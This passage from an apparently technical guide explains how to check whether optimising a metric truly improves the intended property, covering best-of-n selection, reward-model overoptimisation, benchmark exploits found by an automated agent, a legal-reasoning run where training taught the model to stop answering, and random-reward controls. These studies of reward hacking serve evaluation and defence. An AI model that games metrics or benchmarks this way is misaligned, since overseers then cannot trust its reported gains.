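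### Apply mild optimisation

The simplest experiment is *best-of-n* selection. One samples $n$ candidates, keeps the one with the highest metric, and compares it with an average candidate on both the metric and the property. This requires no training, and a larger $n$ applies more optimisation pressure. Only the winners and a random comparison sample need the laborious direct measurement of the property.

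Suppose the metric is the property plus an independent error, and both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The metric then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting the highest-scoring of 100 candidates raises the metric by about 3.5 on average. The property rises by half as much, about 1.8, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart.

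Now suppose that one candidate in 1,000 also has an artifact that adds 20 to its metric and nothing to its property.

| Candidates | Metric gain, normal error | Property gain, normal error | Metric gain, with artifact | Property gain, with artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14.6 | 1.0 |

With normal error, the property gain stays at half the metric gain however many candidates there are. With the artifact, this ratio falls from nearly half to a fifteenth as the number of candidates grows, and the property gain itself peaks and then declines. A steady ratio is reassuring, but a falling one is a warning even while the property is still improving. Reading the winners also helps, because at $n = 100$ about one in ten has the artifact, compared with one in 1,000 candidates before selection.

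When optimisation pressure is very weak, one can test a metric without selecting among candidates. If training slightly favours candidates with a higher metric $U$, the gain in the property $V$ per unit of metric gain is $\text{Cov}(U,V)/\text{Var}(U)$, which one can estimate from labelled samples. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a similar argument to show why expert ratings should rise whenever they correlate positively with the metric on a given set of prompts. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) predicts the whole curve of human gain in advance, also for small changes to the model.

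Such estimates can't show the effect of stronger optimisation pressure. In the example, the artifact lowers the ratio only from 0.50 to 0.42, and about 60% of samples of 500 labelled candidates would contain no artifact.

### When the error has heavier tails

If a single artifact added a fixed amount to the score, the property gain would eventually recover as the number of candidates grew, because several candidates would have the artifact and selection would choose the best of them. But if errors can be arbitrarily large and large ones are not very rare, selection can keep finding candidates with larger errors instead.

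In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the error is independent of the property, the effect of selecting for an extremely high metric depends on the tails of their distributions. A tail is heavy if, roughly, large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If the error has a heavy tail and the property's tail is sufficiently lighter, then in the limit the selected candidates are on average no better than an ordinary candidate. If the error's tail is as light as a normal distribution's and the property has no upper limit, the gain in the property grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who do not assume independence, find that under a power law the metric and the property can even become negatively correlated.

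A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a fraction $1/t^2$ of a model's responses have a reward above $t$, for every $t$ above 1. A policy could behave like the model 99% of the time and spend the other 1% on responses with a reward above 1,000. Its average reward would rise by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.4.

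Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions of two open *reward models*, networks trained to predict which responses people prefer. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses looked roughly normal. A targeted search found sequences with higher scores, but a chatbot that used the best of them 1% of the time would gain only 0.03 in reward for a divergence of 13 nats. These results are mildly reassuring, but a sample of 16,000 would probably miss an artifact that appears once in 100,000 responses. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

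Without independence, selecting the highest-scoring answers can favour wrong ones even when scores are normally distributed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a competition between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose half of all answers are right. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 2 is right 67% of the time, but one that scores 4 is right only 14% of the time. Wrong answers outnumber right ones at the highest scores, despite their lower average, because their scores vary more.

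Other shapes are possible. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Testing at one value of $n$ can't distinguish these, so it is better to test at several.

### When the candidates differ only in the artifact

The ratio between the two gains depends on the candidates as well as the metric. In the normal example, if every candidate had the same amount of the property, picking the highest-scoring of 100 would still raise the metric by 2.5 units but would not improve the property.

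ECE measures calibration over a whole set of answers, so the candidates have to be versions of a model, such as different prompts or training checkpoints. If 100 versions of the model in the running example were perfectly calibrated and made independent mistakes, chance alone would give them an average measured ECE of about 0.014, and the best would score about 0.001. Choosing a version on one half of the questions and measuring the gain on the other half removes this false improvement.

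A metric that does well on varied candidates can therefore fail on similar ones. Late in training, when a model's responses have become similar in quality, the remaining differences in score may be mostly artifact, so the test is worth repeating on candidates from a partly trained model. A metric can also pass the test because none of the candidates has the artifact, even though training might later produce it.

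### Selection and reinforcement learning

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, is the best-known comparison of selection with reinforcement learning. To avoid the expense of human ratings, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

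In both methods the gold score rose and then fell as the small model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. Under selection, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the decline was gentler.

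Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than selection for the same change in score, so KL is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small model's score instead, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They noted that independent, normally distributed errors could never make the gold score fall, and attributed most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model had trained on.

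Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence from selecting the best of $n$ responses as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 3.6 nats for $n = 100$. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites proofs that this formula is only an upper bound. For example, a model that always gave the same response would have a divergence of zero for any $n$.

The 2022 study also found no clear law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the KL divergence is at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Optimising beyond $K \approx \log M$ therefore gains nothing, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

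They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain there. Growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%. The experiments reweighted or selected existing responses without training a model, and no people rated the responses.

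Passing a selection test doesn't guarantee that a metric is safe for training. In preliminary tests for *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), selecting from up to 256 responses didn't lower the gold score, so the researchers moved that part of the study to reinforcement learning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a written marking scheme as the reward and tested it on a different medical benchmark. With longer training, the gold score fell from a peak of 31.2% around update 240 to an average of 28.2% over updates 400 to 600, while the training metric rose to 72% on the same benchmark.

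*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found a larger gap with reward models that write out their reasoning. Over 140 updates, the rating from the model's own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The size of that fall is uncertain because gold ratings could change by more than 100 points within ten updates. The paper does not claim that people would have seen a decline.

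The best metric for selection is not always the best for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for selection, yet can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Selection uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them, so training may be very slow if the ranking is correct but the distances are tiny.

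### Artifacts nobody thought of

A list of tests covers only the artifacts that someone has thought of or found among the sampled candidates. Automated search can find more. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, and it reached nearly perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

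They then alternated between attacking the benchmarks and repairing them. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of the four had no exploitable tasks left within three rounds.

However, BenchJack searches using eight types of flaw that the researchers compiled from past incidents, so it is better at finding new examples of known types than at finding new types. "No exploitable tasks left" means only that this search found none. Most of the eight types also concern the security of the grading process rather than the definition of a metric. For a confidence metric, the equivalent would be to train a model to raise the metric while lowering a trusted measure of the property. This search doesn't need a list of flaws, but it can find only behaviour that the model can produce.

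Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that nobody can predict when more optimisation will become harmful. The successful prediction up to $n = 60{,}000$ suggests that this is too pessimistic for one metric, one model and one method of optimisation. But that prediction extended a curve fitted to gold scores, so it required first measuring the property at lower optimisation pressure, and it provides little evidence about a model that later discovers a new kind of artifact.

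## Telling during and after training whether the property improved

Tests before training can miss artifacts that appear only as the model changes, so someone also has to measure the property during and after training. Both measurements need *trusted labels*, a set of correct answers kept out of training.

### Tracking the metric alongside trusted labels

At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the model answers the trusted questions, and the evaluator computes both the metric and the accuracy from those answers. If the two came from different sets of questions, a difference in difficulty could look like decoupling. Other useful measurements are the share of responses that contain an answer, the average response length and the number of different final answers.

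The number of labels determines how small a change one can detect. Suppose two checkpoints with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ answer separate samples of questions. A two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

labelled answers per checkpoint. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors required for significance, and the 0.84 raises the chance of reaching it from 50% to 80%. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 1,530 answers per checkpoint. With 200 answers per checkpoint, the test could reliably detect only a fall of about 14 points.

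The test usually needs fewer questions if it reuses the same ones at every checkpoint. If a share $b$ of the questions go from right to wrong and a share $c$ go from wrong to right, the bracket becomes $b + c - (b-c)^2$. With $b = 0.10$ and $c = 0.05$, accuracy again falls by 5 points, but about 460 questions are enough. The reduction depends on how many answers switch between right and wrong. If the answers at the two checkpoints were unrelated, 49% would switch, and the test would need 1,530 questions again.

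Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, though the chance is lower when the tests share questions. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 keeps the overall chance below 5% but raises the number of questions needed from 460 to about 880.

Keeping the checkpoint with the best trusted score produces a false improvement, as choosing by ECE does. If 20 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 60% and each answered 500 new questions, the best would score about 64% on average. The final accuracy should therefore come from a second trusted set that nobody used to make decisions during the run.

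### The gap and the rolling correlation

Two summary numbers can make the comparison easier to follow. Let $U_t$ be the metric's average at checkpoint $t$ and $V_t$ the average of the trusted measure. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the signed gap $U_t - V_t$ and suggests also reporting how much it has changed since the start:

$$\Delta_t = (U_t - V_t) - (U_0 - V_0)$$

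Subtracting the starting gap between the metric and the property removes any constant error in the metric. In one of Wahi's examples, a change to a prompt raised the rate at which an automatic judge approved a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects, so the gap grew by 57 points.

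Wahi warns that the gap depends on the units of both scores. If the metric rises by 0.20 and accuracy rises by 0.02, the gap grows by 0.18. If the metric were divided by 20, it would rise by only 0.01 and the gap would shrink. The gap also stays the same when the metric and the property both fall by 0.10, so both scores need to appear next to the gap.

The *rolling correlation* is the correlation between the metric and the trusted measure over the most recent responses. It doesn't depend on units, but it can still be misleading.

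- It falls when the scores stop varying. Suppose the metric is the property plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the property also has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71. If training makes the responses more alike, so that the property's standard deviation drops to 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.10, although the metric is as accurate as before.
- It can stay high while the averages diverge. An artifact that adds the same amount to every response raises the metric without changing the correlation.
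- It is noisy. With 128 independent responses and no true relation, values between about −0.17 and 0.17 are common.

Similar scores are also a problem when comparing models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation and safety research, cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the top models' scores were close together. A low correlation among those models would be weak evidence against a benchmark. A better test of the metric uses responses of deliberately varied quality.

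### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) applied diagnostics like these to a reward that had little to do with the property. They trained Qwen3-8B on 476 yes-or-no legal questions from 16 tasks, with a prompt that told the model to end its response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward was a weighted sum of the number of legal citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length in words (0.3), each measured against the starting model's output. It did not depend on whether the response gave the correct answer, or any answer at all.

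The table shows the results on 320 other questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when answering | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Almost all of the fall in accuracy came from missing answers. Accuracy among the remaining answers rose, but this is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability, because there were only about 35 of them. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among the answers given fell from 54.2% before training to 20.0% after, when the model gave only five answers.

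Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as strategic abstention and show that never answering is an optimal response to such a reward. If the answer line earns no reward, leaving it out doesn't reduce the total. The experiment also cut off responses at 256 tokens, but the length reward kept rising up to about 308 words, more than would fit, so an answer line would have taken up space that could earn a reward.

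The model may therefore have learned to avoid answering, or to write at such length that it reached the limit before its answer. The average length of 250 tokens in the second half of training is consistent with both explanations. The researchers say they cannot yet tell which is correct, but that testing the trained model with a higher limit would show this.

Their two diagnostics were less informative than the simple counts in the table. The rolling correlation stayed near zero throughout the run and ended at −0.02. This is what one would expect from a reward unrelated to correctness, but it doesn't show when the collapse began. The second diagnostic, the *Regret Gap*, is

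$$(U_t - U_0) - \alpha\,(V_t - V_0)$$

where $\alpha$ converts the trusted measure into the metric's units. It is the slope of the metric against the trusted measure over the first tenth of training, when the two are supposed to move together. The Regret Gap ended at 1.10, which correctly signals that the reward rose without a matching gain in correctness.

However, the metric and the property had probably diverged before the first tenth of training was over. Between updates 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose while accuracy on the 84 questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. A slope $\alpha$ fitted to such data could be negative, and a fall in the property would then make the Regret Gap smaller. For example, if the metric rises by 1 and the trusted measure falls by 0.2, the gap is 1.4 with $\alpha = 2$ but 0.6 with $\alpha = -2$. Estimating the slope before training, from responses of varied quality,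 would be safer.

The trusted measure also hid most of the damage. In the study, this measure, called "true reward", is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model got about 160 of the 320 questions right and 128 wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it got about 23 right and 12 wrong, for an average of 0.03. Accuracy fell by 43 points, but the true reward fell by only 0.07, because a model that guesses at close to chance loses little reward by not answering. The share of responses with an answer therefore needs its own line on the chart.

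The KL divergence from the starting model gave no warning either. In majority-vote training, the self-assigned reward and KL both jumped during the collapse, but here KL was still below 0.01 when accuracy had fallen to 33.3%.

A third diagnostic, meant to measure how lawyerly a response looks, failed because it depended almost entirely on length. Its average was already 0.84 out of 1 before training and reached 0.98 afterwards. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the reward it monitors. Their automatic citation check was independent but too weak, because it examined only form. All 12 case names it found after training passed, including one that appeared five times and looked like a memorised pattern.

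To fix this, they suggest adding the true reward to the training signal. They estimate that a short correct answer would need a weight of about 2 on this reward to compete with a long response that has no answer. That weight is enough only if the answer is certain to be correct. At 55.6% accuracy, the expected true reward of an answer is only 0.11, so the weight would have to be about 19 for a short attempt to break even. They also recommend requiring the answer at the start of the response and capping the length reward well below the length limit, which would be easier. The results come from one model and one run, so the sizes of the effects could differ elsewhere.

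### Auditing a finished run

Suppose a developer reports that training improved the calibration of the model in the running example. The model still answers 90% of 500 easy questions and 30% of 500 hard ones correctly, but its confidence has changed from 0.95 to 0.63 on the easy questions and from 0.50 to 0.61 on the hard ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
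| ECE, ten bins | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| ECE, one bin per confidence value | 0.125 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.234 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average confidence in right answers | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 0.56 | 0.61 |

**Accuracy** is unchanged, so the lower ECE did not come from better answers.

ECE fell because both confidence values are now in the same bin, 0.6 to 0.7, where average confidence is 0.62 and accuracy is 0.60. The easy questions are underconfident by 0.27 and the hard ones overconfident by 0.31, but these errors almost cancel when averaged. Giving each value its own bin prevents the cancellation and shows that calibration became much worse.

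The Brier score has no bins, so it reflects the errors that cancelled in ECE. It rose by 0.063 on the same 1,000 answers, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.005, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. Its reliability term, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.021 to 0.085, while its resolution term stayed at 0.09.

AUROC is unchanged because easy questions still have slightly higher confidence than hard ones, so picking the least confident answers to check works as well as before. But someone who checked every answer with confidence below 0.60 would previously have checked all the hard questions, and would now check nothing.

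The squeezed values still separate the two groups, which a constant report would not, so recalibration can recover the lost information. Recalibration measures the accuracy at each stated confidence on a separate labelled sample, then replaces 0.63 with about 0.90 and 0.61 with about 0.30. The Brier score would fall to 0.150 with the exact accuracies, better than before training, and would average about 0.152 with accuracies estimated from 100 labelled answers at each level.

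Recalibrating with temperature scaling would fail here, because it can't move a confidence across 0.5, and confidence on the hard questions needs to drop from 0.61 to 0.30. Platt scaling could do this because it fits an intercept as well as a slope, but the slope would have to be about 36, so small changes in stated confidence would cause large changes in the recalibrated confidence.

Squeezing the confidence values together also makes the difference between them easier to lose. Rounding to one decimal place would turn both values into 0.6. If the stated confidence varied between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.02, AUROC would fall from 0.81 to about 0.66. The same variation would have had almost no effect on the original values, which were 0.45 apart.

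According to the audit, training made the stated confidence worse but did not change the ordering. A developer could recalibrate the trained model, but recalibrating the original is simpler, and the result has the same Brier score and is less sensitive to noise.

### Control runs with uninformative rewards

Even when the property improves, the reward may not be the cause. A control run repeats the training with rewards that carry no information about the property, such as a coin toss for each response. If the model still improves, something other than the information in the reward must have caused that improvement.

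In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Anyone who ran only the first experiment might have credited the whole gain to learning from correct answers.

The proposed explanation starts with the training algorithm, GRPO, which limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never restricts it. Random updates can therefore favour what the model was already likely to write. This model already tended to reason in computer code without running it, and the frequency of this habit rose from 65% to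 over 90% under uninformative rewards. Two other model families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often didn't improve.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gain mainly to contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the MATH-500 problem word for word | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| Gave the right answer to the incomplete problem | 53.6% | 2.4% |
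| Completed a newer problem word for word | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gave the right answer to the incomplete newer problem | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The newer problems come from a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench. A model can rarely reconstruct the missing part of a problem it has not seen, so the first column is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data.

They then trained the same Qwen model on 700 newly generated arithmetic problems and tested it on another 300. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but its results with random rewards were unstable and showed little or no gain. This suggests that random rewards had earlier helped the model retrieve memorised answers. The comparison isn't perfect, because long arithmetic with decimals differs from competition problems in more than its novelty, and the arithmetic reward gave partial credit for close answers.

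Wu and colleagues also found that, before training, the Qwen model scored much worse with the standard chat template, the fixed text that wraps each prompt, than without it. Much of the gain therefore had a simpler cause, as training only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template. An audit should test the starting model with several prompts and compare the trained model with the starting model's best score.

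Later experiments suggest that contamination is not the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They calculate that the bias from GRPO's limit is too small to be a useful learning signal. They propose instead that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong responses for random rewards to reinforce.

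In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 2 on synthetic problems that neither could have memorised, though both may have trained on similar ones. One version was from the end of general training, and the other had also begun training on more task-focused data. Both were then trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the responses came from the later version, it improved by 13.7 points on average and the earlier one by 2.9. The number of wrong responses rewarded by chance was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference.

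The prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction may have been enough to bring out mathematical habits that the random updates could then strengthen.

The best of 32 runs overstates what random rewards can do, because choosing that run requires the correct answers, which supply the information that random rewards leave out. The average is a fairer measure and can be far lower. In one set of 16 runs, one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. A fair comparison therefore needs several runs with different random seeds for both the real reward and the random one.

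*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, calls the cause of these gains an open question because the studies differ in prompts, models and training settings. An auditor can still use random rewards as a control without knowing the cause. On MATH-500, training with correct rewards raised the score by 7.7 points more than training with random ones, and only that difference is evidence that the model used the information in the reward. Some of the difference could still reflect better retrieval of memorised answers, so the audit also needs questions the model has not seen.

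### Fresh questions and audit tests

Education researchers use the term *score inflation* for a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in what students know. Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported a clear case in 1991. When an American school district replaced one commercial mathematics test with another, average scores dropped by about half a school year, then climbed back to the old level over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classes, and these students scored about half a school year lower than earlier students had when the district still used it. Most of the gain was specific to whichever test the district was using at the time.

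The old test was an *audit test*, a test of the same subject that nobody was preparing for. Audit tests usually have low stakes, because teachers have a reason to prepare students for a test with consequences. Koretz and Sheila Barron found that Kentucky's mathematics gains in the 1990s were several times as large on the state's high-stakes test as on a national test with no consequences for schools.

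A low-stakes test, or audit test, for a model is one that developers don't use for training or for choosing between checkpoints. They should run it on the model before and after training. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on the benchmark used in development and from 55% to 60% on the audit test, about a quarter of the gain has transferred. Comparing gains is safer than comparing scores, because the audit test may be harder.

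An audit test can underestimate a real improvement if it covers different skills. New questions written to the same specification test for memorisation, while questions in a new format or on a related topic test how widely the improvement applies. If the gain appears on the first kind of test but not the second, the improvement is probably real but narrow.

Small audit tests are often inconclusive. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest too recent to be in the model's training data. That fits the contamination explanation, but the contest has only 30 problems. At an accuracy of 30%, the standard error of one score is about 8 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate gain.

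An audit test with a different mix of questions can expose squeezed confidence, just as it exposes a constant report. With 200 easy questions and 800 hard ones, the ECE of the squeezed confidence would rise from 0.02 to 0.19, while that of the original confidence would rise only from 0.125 to 0.17.

An audit test is no longer an independent check once developers use its results to choose models. In 2010, Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed including hard-to-predict audit questions in the regular test, so that a growing gap between scores on these and on the other questions would reveal score inflation. Developers could similarly add a few newly written questions to each evaluation and discard them afterwards.

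### Whether the test measures the property

New questions don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is how well a score supports claims about the property it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined the property to be measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

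The review covers articles from six conferences up to 2024, so practice may have changed since. The reviewers' judgements were also uncertain, as two reviewers reading the same article agreed moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". For example, a benchmark should test separately whether a model can follow the required answer format. In the legal study, such a test would distinguish missing answers from wrong ones.

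Comparing models' scores across many benchmarks can give statistical evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. *Factor analysis* estimates a few hidden abilities, called factors, that would explain why models' scores on different tests rise and fall together. If a reasoning benchmark measures reasoning, it should share a factor with other reasoning tests. But larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so a shared factor may partly reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted an ordinary factor model to results on 19 tasks. One factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and model size predicted about half of the variation in that factor.

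In Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, size is one cause of a model's abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, cause its scores. Its two largest factors explained 41% and 36% of the shared variance, so no single factor dominated. But including size may have had little to do with this result. Kearns had also replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, and a version with the curve but without size produced nearly the same factors. The new factors also still correlated with size.

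The model's practical advantage is also uncertain. When it predicted scores on a task left out of the fit, its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

Different tests of validity can also disagree. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which are meant to represent paid professional work. The four did not form a separate factor under a rule fixed in advance, which suggests that they measure much the same thing as the other eight. But three factors predicted held-out scores on these four better than a single general factor did, though the advantage was small and reversed under a different kind of prediction model. Zhu recommends reporting both kinds of test.

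These studies compare different models, so they can't show what happened in one training run. A benchmark that correlates closely with an ability across models not trained on it can stop measuring that ability once a model is trained on it. But auditors can adopt the studies' habit of writing down in advance which other scores should change. If training improved legal reasoning, accuracy should rise on other legal questions and on new wordings of the same ones, whether or not the responses contain more citations. If training improved the model's confidence estimates, people who use them to choose which answers to check should find more mistakes. A gain that appears only in the training metric is most likely an artifact or a very narrow skill.

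### From results to likely causes

Several causes can produce the same pattern, so the table gives the most likely one and a check that could rule it out.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Metric and trusted accuracy both rise | Real improvement, leakage or a better fit to the prompt format | New questions; the starting model with its best prompt; control runs |
| Metric rises, trusted accuracy seems flat | An artifact, or too few labels to see a change | Calculate the smallest detectable change; read the highest-scoring responses |
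| Metric rises, fewer responses contain an answer | Abstention, or answers cut off by a length limit | Repeat the test with a higher limit; report accuracy when answering |
| Gap grows, but both scores rise | A difference in units, or a partial artifact | Put both scores on a common scale; compare gains on an audit test |
| Rolling correlation falls, scores hardly vary | Responses have become too similar to test the metric | Score responses of varied quality |
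| Agreement between samples jumps, trusted accuracy falls | One answer is taking over | Count the different final answers across questions |
| ECE falls, Brier score worsens, AUROC is unchanged | Errors cancelling within a bin | Give each confidence value its own bin; recalibrate on separate labels |
| ECE falls, AUROC drops to about 0.5 | Nearly constant confidence | Look at the spread of confidence values; return to an earlier checkpoint |
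| ECE falls, accuracy rises, stated confidence is unchanged | Better answers, with no better knowledge of which are wrong | Compare the average confidence in wrong answers |
| Trained consistency check improves, held-out check worsens | The model has learned to pass one check | Measure accuracy on questions with known outcomes |
| Random rewards produce nearly the same gain | Prompt format, memorised answers or an existing ability | More random seeds; incomplete benchmark problems; new questions |
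| Gain disappears on new questions of the same kind | Leakage, or a test too small to show the gain | Check the sample size; test for memorised questions |
| Gain holds on new questions but not on related tasks | A real but narrow skill | Limit the claim to the tasks tested |
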